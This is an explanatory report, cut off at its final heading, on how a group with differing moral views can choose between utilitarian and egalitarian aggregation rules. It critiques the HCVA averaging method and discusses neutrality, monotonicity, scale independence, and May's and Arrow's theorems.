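# How a group with different moral views can choose one ethical principle without bias

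## What is a group choosing when it chooses an ethical principle?

In this report, an ethical principle is a rule for how a group should combine its members' conflicting judgements or interests when it must make one decision. Social choice theory, the branch of economics and philosophy that studies procedures for making joint decisions, has produced many such rules, and the choice among them is partly a moral one. The two that come up most often are utilitarianism, under which the group maximises the total benefit, and egalitarianism, under which it attends first to whoever fares worst. Maximising the total may serve one member very badly, while putting the worst-off member first may leave the others much worse off than they would otherwise be.

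The members may also disagree about the principle. In most existing methods, the designer of the procedure picks one. In *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Trevorrow and Ajmeri proposed asking the members which principle they favour and averaging the answers. Whether that is fair depends first on what the members would be reporting.

### Wanting an outcome and favouring a principle

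Trevorrow and Ajmeri imagine two citizens, Alice and Charlie, whose city must decide how a hospital shares out its resources and where to put a new metro station. Each wants the station close to home, and Charlie also wants the hospital to spend on his needs. But Charlie is a utilitarian, and Alice is an egalitarian who thinks that the hospital should treat all patients as equals and that every citizen should have access to the metro. If the city builds stations only where most people live, which is not where Charlie lives, he doesn't get the station he wanted, but the city follows the principle he believes in. The decision violates Alice's principle because it passes over the smaller districts.

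Each citizen has a set of personal wants and a principle preference, meaning a view about which ethical principle the group should follow. A citizen may prefer a principle that doesn't best serve their own wants, and may prefer different principles for different subjects. A third citizen, Bob, prefers egalitarian decisions in the hospital and utilitarian ones about the metro. Some people surely favour whichever principle benefits them. A member of a comfortable majority, for example, has an obvious reason to like utilitarianism. This makes principle preferences hard to observe, though they are still distinct from wants.

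In the literature, a personal value system records how much each value, such as tradition, pleasure or safety, matters to an agent and how far each available action serves or damages it. Trevorrow and Ajmeri score the agent's preference between two values from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means indifference, and each action's effect on a value from −1 to +1. In their example, Alice prefers tradition to pleasure at 0.8. She scores a policy at −0.9 for tradition and +1 for pleasure, so her total is 0.8 × (−0.9) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.52 and she opposes it. She also prefers egalitarianism to utilitarianism at 0.9, but the calculation does not use that preference.

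People can differ on either component. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, describe four friends choosing between a private car and car sharing. One rates the private car 7 out of 7 for safety, while another rates it 3 because he thinks he drives badly. These two disagree about what is safe, regardless of how much safety matters to each. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a near-consensus on what values mean and lets only their importance vary. This assumption fails on polarised subjects. Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, give the example of security, which some people connect with gun control and others with owning a gun. A compromise between those two readings may be a view that nobody holds.

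### The distance formula

Suppose each agent i has given a judgement R_i(j) on each item j, where an item might be an action scored against a value, or a comparison of two values. The group needs a single number R_S(j) for each item. Together these numbers form its consensus, and the literature chooses the consensus that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

U_p = ( Σ_i Σ_j w_i · |R_i(j) − R_S(j)|^p )^(1/p)

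The formula raises the gap between each agent's judgement and the consensus to the power p, multiplies it by the agent's weight w_i, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. If all agents count equally, every weight is 1. The number p runs from 1 to infinity and controls how much a large gap counts relative to small ones. A gap of 1 counts as much as ten gaps of 0.1 at p = 1, a hundred at p = 2 and a thousand at p = 3. At p = ∞, only the largest gap matters.

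If five agents of equal weight judge a single item at 0, 0, 0, 0.2 and 1, three candidates for the consensus compare as follows.

| Consensus | Sum of gaps (p = 1) | Sum of squared gaps (p = 2) | Largest gap (p = infinity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **1.20** | 1.040 | 1.00 |
| 0.24 | 1.52 | **0.752** | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 2.30 | 1.090 | **0.50** |

The bold figure is the lowest in its column, and no other consensus would give a lower one. At p = 1 the consensus is the median, 0, because moving it up would bring it closer to two agents but further from three, increasing the total distance. At p = 2 it is the mean, 0.24, and at p = ∞ it is 0.5, the midpoint between the two extreme judgements. Other values of p give a consensus between these, such as about 0.15 at p = 1.5, 0.36 at p = 3 and 0.47 at p = 10.

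Moving the agent at 1 down to 0.3 would not change the p = 1 consensus, and removing two of the three agents at 0 would not change the consensus at infinity. None of the five agents gave a judgement of 0.24 or 0.5, which illustrates the worry of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues that a single consensus can fail to represent the people whose views it combines.

### How p became an ethical principle

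The formula had a different meaning when it entered the study of group decisions. Yu (1973), in *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, started from each member's utility function and defined a "utopia point" for the group, where roughly every member gets the best they could hope for. The group's regret at a decision was its distance from that point. Freimer and Yu (1976), in *Some New Results on Compromise Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, showed that with two people, a small p emphasizes the group's utility and a larger p gives more weight to individual regrets. They also built an example to show that the results behind this interpretation can hardly extend to three or more people, so in Yu's setting it is well supported only for pairs.

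*Distance-based consensus methods* (González-Pachón and Romero, 1999) uses distances between rankings and presents three models as optimisation techniques: one minimises total disagreement, one minimises the largest disagreement, and one covers both. *The design of socially optimal decisions in a consensus scenario* (González-Pachón and Romero, 2011) adapts Yu's distances to pairwise comparisons and describes a conflict between the majority principle and respect for minorities. *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles* (González-Pachón and Romero, 2016) introduces the philosophers' names and derives three ethical principles as special cases of minimising a distance. Minimising total disagreement and minimising the largest disagreement remained the method's two extremes and changed little between 1999 and 2016, but they were given much more ambitious names.

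*Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) applies the formula to value systems and uses an algorithm that can solve it for any p. Earlier techniques worked only for p = 1 and infinity. The paper tests the method on survey data from 34 European countries, comparing religiosity with permissiveness. With equal weights, the consensus preference for religiosity was 0.504 at p = 1 and 0.580 at infinity, the midpoint between the most religious country, Georgia (0.94), and the least, the Czech Republic (0.22). Weighting countries by population lowered the p = 1 result to 0.444, which tips the consensus towards permissiveness. The result at infinity did not change, because in the paper's version of the formula the weights drop out as p goes to infinity.

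That last result comes from how the formula applies the weights. *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making* (Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2024) raises the weight to the power p along with the gap. In that version the weights still matter when p is infinite, so a populous country keeps its extra influence even under the "egalitarian" rule.

In *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (2024), Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues extended the method to rankings and applied it to residents' views on energy policy in a Dutch municipality. They call p itself the ethical principle, and that usage has persisted. They note that earlier work had studied the ethical meaning of the consensus only for p = 1 and p = infinity.

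### What the labels capture and what they miss

Setting p = 1 resembles utilitarianism in that both optimise a plain sum, but p = 1 minimises total disagreement, while utilitarianism maximises total welfare. Minimising total disagreement maximises total welfare only if every agent loses welfare in proportion to the gap between its judgement and the consensus, and all lose it at the same rate. Bentham's principle doesn't require this. If the fifth agent in the example stands to lose her home while the other four have a mild opinion, a utilitarian may well decide in her favour, but the consensus at p = 1 stays at 0.

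The term "egalitarian" is further from its usual meaning. At p = infinity the method minimises the largest disagreement, so the worst-off member is whoever is furthest from the consensus, who could be the richest person in the group. Salas-Molina and colleagues illustrate the two extremes with a city choosing between a car park, which suits the driving majority, and a bike lane, which suits the cyclists, who are worse off. The cyclists are worse off because of how they travel, but such facts affect the formula's result only if they show up as distance between judgements.

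The rule does not make people equal either. González-Pachón and Romero's third principle, which they associate with Marx, requires all agents to be equally far from the consensus. No such point exists in the example, because the only point equally far from 0 and 1 is 0.5, which is just 0.3 from the agent at 0.2. Lera-Leri and colleagues leave this principle out because it often has no solution.

The formula at p = infinity does not distinguish between consensuses with the same largest gap, even when their average gaps differ. Salas-Molina and colleagues used data in which seven recreationists compared five criteria for a forest plan in Lycksele, Sweden. Moving from p = 1 to infinity cut the largest gap from 6 to 4 and raised the average gap from 1.05 to 3.03. When the researchers minimised both measures together, they found a consensus with the same largest gap of 4 and an average of only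 1.13. An egalitarian who cares about the worst-off first and everybody else second would insist on this consensus, so the average of 3.03 is weak evidence of how much egalitarianism raises the average gap.

*A Story of Consistency* (2023) derives classical utilitarianism and the egalitarian max-min principle from axioms, without using distances. The two principles share four axioms, including unanimity and anonymity (it does not matter who holds which preference), and differ only in which version of a consistency requirement they adopt. On that account they are rivals with no positions in between. The p scale adds a continuum of intermediate positions, but their moral meaning is unclear. At p = 2, the consensus is the mean, which minimises the squared gaps. Salas-Molina and colleagues concede that values other than 1, 2 and infinity are hard to interpret, and in their data all values from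 3 upwards gave much the same result as infinity. An agent's choice of p also does not fully show which principle it favours. In the population-weighted European data, Lera-Leri and colleagues found that p = 2.5 gave a consensus nearer the egalitarian one for judgements of actions, but slightly nearer the utilitarian one for preferences between values.

Many moral views have no place on the line. Someone who holds that the hospital must keep its promises to patients already admitted, whatever the totals, is stating a duty, which no value of p can express. The same is true of rights, and of the view that a good council would act with honesty or courage. Trevorrow and Ajmeri consider only the two poles and mixtures of them, and they suggest removing non-negotiable matters, such as whatever the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits, before any aggregation. That is sensible, but it means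 someone has already decided which duties are non-negotiable. The line also leaves out some rules for combining preferences. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists random choice, choice by the individual user and deliberation, none of which is a value of p, alongside consensus and max-min welfare as rules that encode different normative priorities.

The scale is still useful as a model. When a group disagrees only about how far to favour the total or the person most at odds with the result, the scale gives its members something definite to choose.

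### What an agent can report

An agent can state its principle preference as a point on the scale. A report of 1.5 means it leans towards utilitarianism but does not fully endorse it. This format is compact but leaves out a good deal, such as whether the agent would rather settle for 1 or 2.

A report can instead give a graded comparison of two principles, like Alice's 0.9 for egalitarianism over utilitarianism. This shows the strength of a preference but doesn't specify a value of p, so someone must decide how to convert it into one. Such comparisons can also be hard to collect. Trevorrow and Ajmeri built theirs from a European survey item on whether differences in living standards should be small in a fair society. They counted agreement as egalitarian and disagreement as utilitarian, which gave 1,394 egalitarian answers and 188 utilitarian ones for Austria. But many utilitarians would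 also agree with the statement, because they think money does more for the poor than for the rich.

The agent can instead rank the principles from best to worst. A ranking needs no numerical scale and could include a theory of duties as easily as a value of p, but it doesn't show how strongly the agent prefers one principle to another.

Two examples will serve from here on. All agents in them count equally.

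**Example 1.** Five agents each name a point on the p scale. Two thoroughgoing utilitarians name 1, one agent who leans utilitarian names 1.5, one who favours the principle that yields the mean names 2, and one thoroughgoing egalitarian names infinity.

**Example 2.** Twenty agents rank three principles: U (utilitarian), M (a middle principle) and E (egalitarian).

| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
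|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | E | M | U |
| 9 | M | U | E |

One can think of M as p = 2, but the agents can rank the three principles without assigning a number to any of them. The eleven who rank E first may consider M almost as good as E, or hardly better than U.

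## How does averaging choose a principle, and where does bias enter?

The simplest way to combine the reports in Example 1 is to take their mean. The five agents report 1, 1, 1.5, 2 and infinity, so the mean is infinite. The group therefore adopts the principle the lone egalitarian named, and would still do so if a thousand utilitarians joined.

An analyst can avoid this by replacing infinity with a large finite number. Trevorrow and Ajmeri use 10, because a higher p hardly changes the consensus in their data. But the mean is 3.1 with 10 and 21.1 with 100, although no agent has changed its view. The analyst could also average 1/p, which runs from 1 at the utilitarian end to 0 at the egalitarian end, so there is no infinity to replace. The mean of 1/p is 0.633, which corresponds to a p of about 1.58.

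### The scale decides the mean

The table compares six ways of averaging the same five reports. The last column applies the resulting p to the five judgements from the earlier example (0, 0, 0, 0.2 and 1).

| What the analyst averages | Resulting p | Consensus on the five judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 1/p² | 1.36 | 0.11 |
| 1/p | 1.58 | 0.16 |
| 1/√p | 2.01 | 0.24 |
| p, with 10 for infinity | 3.1 | 0.37 |
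| p, with 100 for infinity | 21.1 | 0.49 |
| p itself | infinity | 0.50 |

An analyst who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing the scale used for averaging. Suppose the analyst averages 1/p^k for some positive k and then converts the mean back into a p. When k is very large, the reports of 1.5, 2 and infinity contribute almost nothing, so the mean approaches 2/5 and p approaches 1. When k is very small, each of the four finite reports contributes almost 1, so the mean approaches 4/5 and p grows without limit. The result changes smoothly with k, so some choice of k produces any given p above 1. All of these scales keep the principles in the same order, and that order is the only information the agents have given about them.

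Replacing infinity with 10 on the scale seems harmless if p = 10 and p = infinity give nearly the same consensus, and whether they do depends on the data. Lera-Leri and colleagues define a "limit point", the p beyond which the consensus is practically the egalitarian one. The limit points were 6 and 7 in their European data, and 13 and 15 in their Dutch energy data. At p = 10 the Dutch consensus still ranked cost-effectiveness first and the preservation of nature and landscape second, whereas at infinity all five values tied.

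One could instead space the principles so that equal steps on the scale move the consensus by equal amounts. But how far a step moves the consensus also depends on the group's judgements, so an agent's report would count differently from one decision to the next. The principles can also be labelled with parameters other than p. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) uses a different parameter, ρ, to move between the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, with ρ equal to 1 at the utilitarian end, and argues that selecting a single parameter is far simpler than choosing an arbitrary aggregation function. That is reasonable when one person selects the parameter, but when a group averages its members' choices, using ρ can give a different principle from using p.

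The same difficulty arises wherever people average preferences. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages the weights that stakeholders give to different features of an outcome, and notes that this requires a common normalisation. Suppose one person cares only about the first of two features and another cares equally about both. If each person's weights must add up to 1, the average favours the first feature by 3 to 1. If the squares of the weights must add up to 1, the ratio is about 2.4 to 1. Here the analyst at least has two familiar conventions, and they give similar answers, but for ethical principles the answers in the table range from 1.36 to infinity.

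Abia Alonso and colleagues call the choice of p a policy lever. They say that p = 1 risks ignoring minorities, p = infinity risks ignoring the majority, and the values in between carry no risk of bias, though they concede that the right value is hard to find. They are right about the two extremes, but an intermediate p can still be a biased choice if the person who picked the scale also, in effect, picked p.

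### How the 2025 method works

Trevorrow and Ajmeri do not average reported values of p. In their method, Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation (HCVA), each agent gives a graded comparison of the two principles, such as Alice's 0.9 for egalitarianism over utilitarianism. Combining these comparisons into one already requires a value of p, and choosing either the median (p = 1) or the midpoint of the extremes (p = infinity) would prejudge the question. HCVA tries many values of p and averages over them:

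1. The program combines the agents' principle preferences with the distance formula at p = 1.0, then at 1.1, 1.2 and so on.
2. It stops when an increase of 0.1 in p makes a difference of less than 0.005.
3. It averages all the results it has obtained.
4. It selects the p whose result lies closest to that average, to one decimal place.
5. It uses this p to combine the agents' personal value systems, once for their preferences between values and once for their judgements of actions.

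The five judgements from the earlier example can serve as preferences between the two principles, where 0 means that an agent wholly prefers utilitarianism and 1 means that it wholly prefers egalitarianism. Three agents are then complete utilitarians, one leans strongly towards utilitarianism at 0.2, and one is a complete egalitarian.

| p | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
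| Group's preference for egalitarianism | 0 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Beyond p = 3.4, the result changes by less than 0.005 per step, so the run ends. The 25 results average 0.24. The result at p = 2.0 is closest to that average, so the group's principle is p = 2.0.

The paper's description of the stopping rule can be read in two ways. One passage compares successive values of p, presumably meaning the results they produce, while another compares successive values of the distance U_p. The difference matters little in the example above, where the second reading gives a p of 2.1 or 2.2, but it can matter a great deal. In the paper's survey figures for five countries, the share of egalitarian answers ranges from 57% in the Czech Republic to 88% in Austria. If one takes these shares as the countries' principle preferences, the group's preference is 0.81 at both p = 1.0 and p = 1.1.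 A program that compares results would stop there and choose p = 1.0 or 1.1 for five countries that all lean egalitarian, while one that compares distances would continue.

Trevorrow and Ajmeri acknowledge that the method produces "a diluted aggregation that still contains some biases", and they warn that a larger stopping threshold lowers the chosen p. In the five-agent example, the result changes by only 0.008 between p = 1.0 and p = 1.1, so on the first reading a threshold of 0.01 would end the run immediately and leave the group with p = 1.0 or 1.1. A threshold of 0.001 would give 2.7 or 2.8. They chose 0.005 because it produced good results, and they suggest that convergence voting, which starts from pairwise comparisons, would be less biased.

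Increasing p in steps of 0.1 is also a choice of scale. The program collects about as many results between p = 1 and p = 2 as between p = 2 and p = 3, although the consensus in the example moves twice as far over the first interval. Equal steps in 1/p would give a different average and possibly a different principle.

### The test on survey data

Trevorrow and Ajmeri tested HCVA on the 2016 European Social Survey, treating 23 countries as the agents and giving each equal weight. They derived the personal value systems from three questions: how important it is to follow traditions, how important it is to have a good time, and whether the respondent favours an EU-wide social benefit scheme. They derived the principle preferences from a question about differences in living standards. The test assumes that nobody changed an answer to suit their own interests.

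HCVA chose p = 2.5. Its four competitors were a fixed p of 1, a fixed p of 10, a "transition point", and the method of Salas-Molina and colleagues, which applies several principles at once. Each country ranked the five resulting consensuses by closeness to its own value system. A first-past-the-post count recorded only the top choices, and a Borda count gave four points for a first place, three for a second and so on down to zero. The researchers also measured the residuals, the normalised distances between each country's value system and the consensus.

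| Method | p | First places | Borda score | Median residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCVA | 2.5 | 10 | 76 | 0.114 |
| Transition point | 2.2 | 7 | 70 | 0.062 |
| Several principles at once | none | 1 | 39 | 0.076 |
| Fixed utilitarian | 1 | 4 | 27 | 0.318 |
| Fixed egalitarian | 10 | 1 | 18 | 0.651 |

HCVA came first in both counts, although its median residual was nearly twice that of the transition point. Its residuals had a lower variance, 0.006 against 0.008 for both the transition point and the multi-principle method. With individual respondents as the agents, HCVA was the first choice of 23,004 out of 39,939, and the transition point was the first choice of 11,119.

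The margins behind these votes are tiny. The consensus preference for tradition over pleasure lies between 0.35 and 0.37 under all five methods, and support for the benefit scheme lies between −0.02 and 0. To two decimal places, HCVA and the transition point give identical judgements of the scheme and differ by 0.01 in the preference between the two values. A vote records which consensus is nearest, but not by how much. The residuals don't show this either, because the normalisation hides the absolute size of the gaps. The fixed egalitarian and multi-principle consensuses are the same to two decimal places, yet their median residuals are 0.651 and 0.076.

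### A competitor that ignores principle preferences

Lera-Leri and colleagues devised the transition point to help a decision-maker judge whether a given p leans utilitarian or egalitarian. It is the p at which the consensus is equally far from the fully utilitarian consensus and the fully egalitarian one. To find it, one starts at p = 1 and raises p in small steps, measuring both distances each time. The transition point was near 3 in the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 in the European data. It is an odd way to choose a principle, because it depends only on personal value systems and would stay the same if every agent changed its mind about ethics.

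Even so, it beat HCVA in most of the further tests. Trevorrow and Ajmeri kept the countries' personal value systems and generated eight sets of artificial principle preferences. In some, the agents favoured principles whose consensus suited their own values, and in others they opposed such principles. In two sets, the agents all leaned egalitarian or all leaned utilitarian, whatever their values.

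| Artificial principle preferences | Transition point: first places (Borda) | HCVA: first places (Borda) |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with own values, upper quartile of strength | 7 (70) | **10 (76)** |
| Aligned with own values, lower quartile of strength | **15 (82)** | 2 (57) |
| All egalitarian | **11 (75)** | 6 (63) |
| All utilitarian | **15 (79)** | 4 (52) |
| Supporting own values, top 75% of consensuses | **12 (76)** | 6 (57) |
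| Supporting own values, top 50% | **15 (79)** | 4 (52) |
| Opposing own values, top 75% | **15 (79)** | 3 (49) |
| Opposing own values, top 50% | **15 (79)** | 3 (49) |

The transition point won seven of the eight sets. The researchers conclude that HCVA does better when principle preferences align strongly with personal values. The evidence for this is thin, because HCVA won only one of the three sets in which agents supported principles that suited them, and the transition point won the other two. In the set HCVA won, all five methods received exactly the same scores as in the real survey data, so the win probably repeats the original result. HCVA did slightly better among individual respondents. When all of them leaned egalitarian, it received 21,376 first places to the transition point's 13,343, but it still lost narrowly on the Borda count.

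The votes probably don't measure the quality of a method either. The transition point produced the same consensus in every test, because the personal value systems never changed, yet the number of first places it received ranged from 7 to 15. The number varied because the competing consensuses changed. When the closest rival of a consensus near the middle moves away to one side, that consensus gets the votes of everyone on the other side.

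A more basic problem is that the agents judged each consensus by how close it was to their personal values. Charlie, for example, would have marked down the metro plan that followed his own principle, because it put no station near his home. A method designed to respect principle preferences should be tested on whether agents get the principle they prefer, and these scores don't measure that. Trevorrow and Ajmeri note that their measures leave out principle preferences and state that HCVA would perform best on all of them if those preferences were included, but they report no scores for that comparison.

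### Reversing every preference

HCVA, as the paper describes it, fails two tests of whether it responds to principle preferences in the right direction. First, if every agent swapped its view of the two principles, a group that had leaned utilitarian would lean egalitarian by the same amount, so the chosen p should change. Second, if all agents were complete egalitarians, the chosen p should be high. Trevorrow and Ajmeri do not discuss either test, but both failures follow from the five steps above, without any survey.

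Let x_i be agent i's preference for egalitarianism over utilitarianism, on the scale from 0 to 1, and let c_p be the group's preference when the program combines the x_i at a given p. Swapping the principles replaces each x_i with 1 − x_i.

**Reversal.** For any candidate t, the gap between 1 − x_i and 1 − t is the same size as the gap between x_i and t. So if c_p was the best candidate before the swap, 1 − c_p is the best candidate after it, at the same total distance. (At p = 1 an even number of agents can produce a tie, and this assumes the program then takes the midpoint.) The steps between successive results and the distances U_p stay the same size, so the run stops at the same place on either reading of the stopping rule. The average of the results changes from m to 1 − m, so each result stays the same distance from the average and the program selects the same p.

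If the group is unanimous, so that every x_i equals the same number x, then c_p = x and U_p = 0 at every p. The first comparison shows no change, and the run stops with results only for p = 1.0 and perhaps 1.1. Both results equal the average, so the program selects one of these two values of p. This includes the case x = 1, where the program gives a group of complete egalitarians the utilitarian principle or its nearest neighbour.

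In the five-agent example, reversing the preferences 0, 0, 0, 0.2 and 1 gives 1, 1, 1, 0.8 and 0. Four of the five agents are now egalitarians, but the procedure still selects p = 2.0. Likewise, the procedure would have selected p = 2.5 for the 23 countries if each had swapped its answers on utilitarianism and egalitarianism.

The fourth step causes this. The average, 0.24 in the example, measures how strongly the group favours egalitarianism. The program then picks the p that produced a result close to 0.24, but p was only the setting used to combine the preferences in that calculation. The chosen p therefore depends on how spread out the preferences are, not on which principle they favour. The same is true of the transition point, which would be about 2.05 for these five numbers.

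Even when everyone agrees on a principle, p can make a difference, so the result for unanimous groups can't be defended on the ground that it doesn't. People who agree that the worst-off come first may disagree sharply about tradition, pleasure or a benefit scheme, and p then decides whose judgement of these things prevails. It would make no difference if the agents also had identical personal value systems.

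### A missing conversion

The proofs apply to the method as the paper describes it. Trevorrow and Ajmeri's published code could contain a further step that turns a preference into a p. The paper suggests such a step when it states that the group's combined preference "can map to a singular ethical principle" and that the multi-principle competitor received a list of p values derived from the agents' principle preferences. It gives no formula for either conversion.

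The artificial data contain another hint. With the real preferences, the fixed utilitarian consensus took four first places. It kept all four when every agent leaned egalitarian but only one when every agent leaned utilitarian, as one would expect if HCVA had moved towards p = 1 and taken votes from it. This is not conclusive, because the agents' preferences may have been spread differently in the two artificial sets, and the procedure in the text could then also have selected different values of p.

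Applying a formula such as p = 1/(1 − x) to the average preference, x, would easily supply the missing step. The formula gives p = 1 for a group that wholly prefers utilitarianism, 2 for an indifferent group and infinity for one that wholly prefers egalitarianism. This method would pass both checks. In the five-agent example, it would choose p = 1.3, and after the reversal, p = 4.2.

But p = 1/(1 − x)² also passes them, and it gives 1.7 and 17.4. The formulas agree only for complete utilitarians and complete egalitarians. A preference of 0.24 is no reason to use one formula rather than the other, so the analyst would again be choosing the scale.

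## What must a procedure satisfy to count as unbiased?

Each fix for averaging has replaced one arbitrary choice with another. Whether another procedure would do better depends on what "unbiased" means, and people use "bias" for at least four different faults.

A procedure may be biased because it favours some agents. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the question of whose views count "standing", and notes that about a quarter of humanity is under 15 and so has no vote in ordinary elections. Even a procedure that treats its agents equally can be biased if it picks the wrong agents. In the European survey data, for example, giving each country equal weight makes a citizen of a small country count for more than a citizen of a large one.

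A procedure can be biased by favouring some principles, for instance by keeping utilitarianism unless a large majority rejects it. Its result can also depend on choices its designer made, such as the scale, the list of principles or a stopping threshold. Baum adds the choice of how to measure people's views. He cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, which found annual rates from −6% to infinity, so the designer's choice of method may determine the result.

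Finally, a procedure may reward agents for misreporting their views. Trevorrow and Ajmeri give the example of an agent that realises its values are in the minority and pretends to be more egalitarian than it is, to give those values more weight.

Fixing one of these faults does not necessarily fix the others. For example, a procedure that chooses utilitarianism regardless of what agents report treats all agents alike and gives nobody a reason to lie, but it is extremely biased in favor of utilitarianism.

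### The criteria

Social choice theorists have turned these complaints into checkable criteria. The failures in the table come from Examples 1 and 2 and the five-agent test of HCVA, except for those that are self-explanatory.

| Criterion | Requirement | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | If two agents swap reports, the result stays the same. | The chair's favourite wins every tie. |
| Neutrality | If two principles swap places in every report, they swap places in the result. | The group keeps U unless two thirds of the agents reject it. |
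| Unanimity | A principle that every agent puts first wins. | HCVA, as described, gives complete egalitarians a p of 1.0 or 1.1. |
| Monotonicity | More support never hurts a principle. | If all five agents become complete egalitarians, HCVA lowers p from 2.0 to 1.0 or 1.1. |
| Scale independence | Stretching or relabelling the scale, in the same order, leaves the chosen principle the same. | In Example 1, averaging 1/p gives 1.58 and averaging 1/p² gives 1.36. |
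| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order of two principles depends only on how the agents order those two. | In Example 2, the Borda count puts M ahead of E by 29 to 22, but E ahead of M by 11 to 9 if U is off the list. |
| Independence of duplicated options | Adding a near-copy of a principle neither helps nor harms it. | If the list has two versions of E and the eleven split 6 to 5 between them, M wins on first places with 9. |
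| Strategy-proofness | No agent gets a result it likes better by misreporting. | With 10 standing for infinity, the agent who favours 2 can report 1 and pull the mean from 3.1 to 2.9. |
| Fair share for minorities | A minority has some influence, roughly in line with its size. | Over ten similar majority votes, the eleven win ten times and the nine never. |

Anonymity and the fair share concern bias between agents, and neutrality concerns bias between principles. Unanimity and monotonicity require the procedure to respond to preferences in the right direction. Scale independence and the two criteria about the list limit the designer's influence.

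Strategy-proofness protects only against false reports. People can also manipulate a result by changing the society whose values are being combined, which no rule for counting reports can prevent. Baum considers this kind of manipulation in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, for instance through fertility policy or even genocide.

When agents rank principles, a neutrality test can swap any two of them. When agents report points on the p scale, most swaps would put the principles out of order, so the natural test is to reverse the whole scale. There are many ways to do this. One is to replace p with p/(p − 1), which exchanges 1 and infinity and leaves 2 unchanged. The reports in Example 1 then become infinity, infinity, 3, 2 and 1. Averaging 1/p passes this test because the result moves from 1.58 to 2.73, the value the formula gives for 1.58. Averaging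 1/p² fails, but it would pass if the analyst reversed the scale by replacing 1/p² with 1 − 1/p². Because an analyst can make almost any average look neutral by choosing a suitable reversal, neutrality on the p scale means little without scale independence.

It can also be unclear what counts as a duplicate. In *Finding our common moral values*, Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) suggest an approach that helps, although they are addressing a different problem. They note that Lera-Leri and colleagues wanted a method for combining value systems that a computer could run, and did not study the method's formal properties. They expect the classic criteria to cover only some cases, since a value system is more than a ranking of values. They propose new criteria, including minimal decision divergence, which requires the consensus to rank actions as closely as possible to the agents' own rankings.

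Agents can simply rank principles, unlike value systems, so the classic criteria fit principles well. But one could still borrow the idea of looking at decisions, and call two principles duplicates if they would lead the group to the same decisions. By that test, p = 10 would be practically a duplicate of p = ∞ in the European data but not in the Dutch energy data.

### The statistician's "unbiased"

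In statistics, an estimator is unbiased if its average over many random samples equals the true value of what it estimates. The mean report in a random sample of citizens is an unbiased estimate of the mean report in the city. This is a good reason to sample at random, but it doesn't show that the city should adopt its mean p.

Whether an estimate is statistically unbiased also depends on the scale. Suppose half the citizens report p = 1 and the other half report p = 3, so the mean is 2. One report drawn at random is an unbiased estimate of that mean. On the scale 1/p, the same draw is equally likely to be 1 or 1/3, which averages 2/3, so it is a biased estimate of 1/2, the reciprocal of the mean.

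Trevorrow and Ajmeri say they aim to minimise bias toward any principle. There is no true p for their result to match, so the relevant standard is something like neutrality.

### Two principles: majority rule

If the group is choosing between two principles and each agent names one or abstains, a procedure can satisfy most of the criteria at once. May (1952) proved that simple majority rule is the only procedure that always gives a result (possibly a tie) and satisfies anonymity, neutrality and a strict form of monotonicity, under which one extra supporter breaks a tie.

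The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of agents on each side matters. Suppose ten agents favour U and ten favour E. If every agent switches sides, the numbers don't change, so the result must stay the same. Neutrality requires the result to reverse as well, so it must be a tie. If one agent then moves from U to E, strict monotonicity makes E the winner. E still wins if more agents join it, so the larger side always wins.

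The strict form of monotonicity matters because the weaker form in the table would be satisfied by a rule that declares a tie unless one side has two thirds of the votes.

Majority rule is also strategy-proof here, because voting for the principle one likes less can only help that principle. But it doesn't give minorities a fair share. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* raises this complaint about majority voting in general, and concludes that a group must first choose between utilitarian and egalitarian aggregation. That may work for a group choosing a restaurant, but a group choosing between utilitarianism and egalitarianism would have to answer its own question before it could begin.

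May's theorem does not cover HCVA, which uses degrees of preference and can settle anywhere between the two principles.

### Three or more: Arrow's theorem

Majority voting can break down when there is a third principle. Baum illustrates this with the paradox that Condorcet described in 1785, which needs only three agents:

| Agent | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | U | M | E |
| Y | M | E | U |
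| Z | E | U | M |

Two of the three prefer U to M, two prefer M to E, and two prefer E to U. Whichever principle the group adopts, a majority prefers a specific alternative.

Arrow (1951) proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose at least two agents rank three or more principles, and they may hold any rankings at all. The procedure must turn these into a complete and consistent group ranking, satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, and rank one principle above another whenever all agents do. Any procedure that meets these conditions makes one agent a dictator, whose strict preferences become the group's whatever the others prefer. A dictatorship violates anonymity, so no procedure that treats agents alike can meet the other conditions.

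The usual proof shows that power must concentrate. A set of agents is decisive if the group ranks one principle above another whenever every member of the set does. The set of all agents is decisive, by unanimity. The next step is to divide a decisive set into two parts and give the first part X's ranking, the second part Y's, and everyone outside the set Z's.

Both parts prefer M to E, so the group does too. If the group also ranks U above E, it sides with the first part against everyone else, and by independence it must do so whenever people divide in the same way over U and E. If it does not rank U above E, then E is at least level with U, and since M is above E, M must be above U. The group then sides with the second part against everyone else. Either way, a smaller set decides the ranking of one pair of principles, and a further argument extends its power to all pairs. Repeating the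 division eventually leaves one agent with that power.

Dropping the full ranking doesn't help if agents can misreport, even though the group needs only a winner.

### Misreporting: the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

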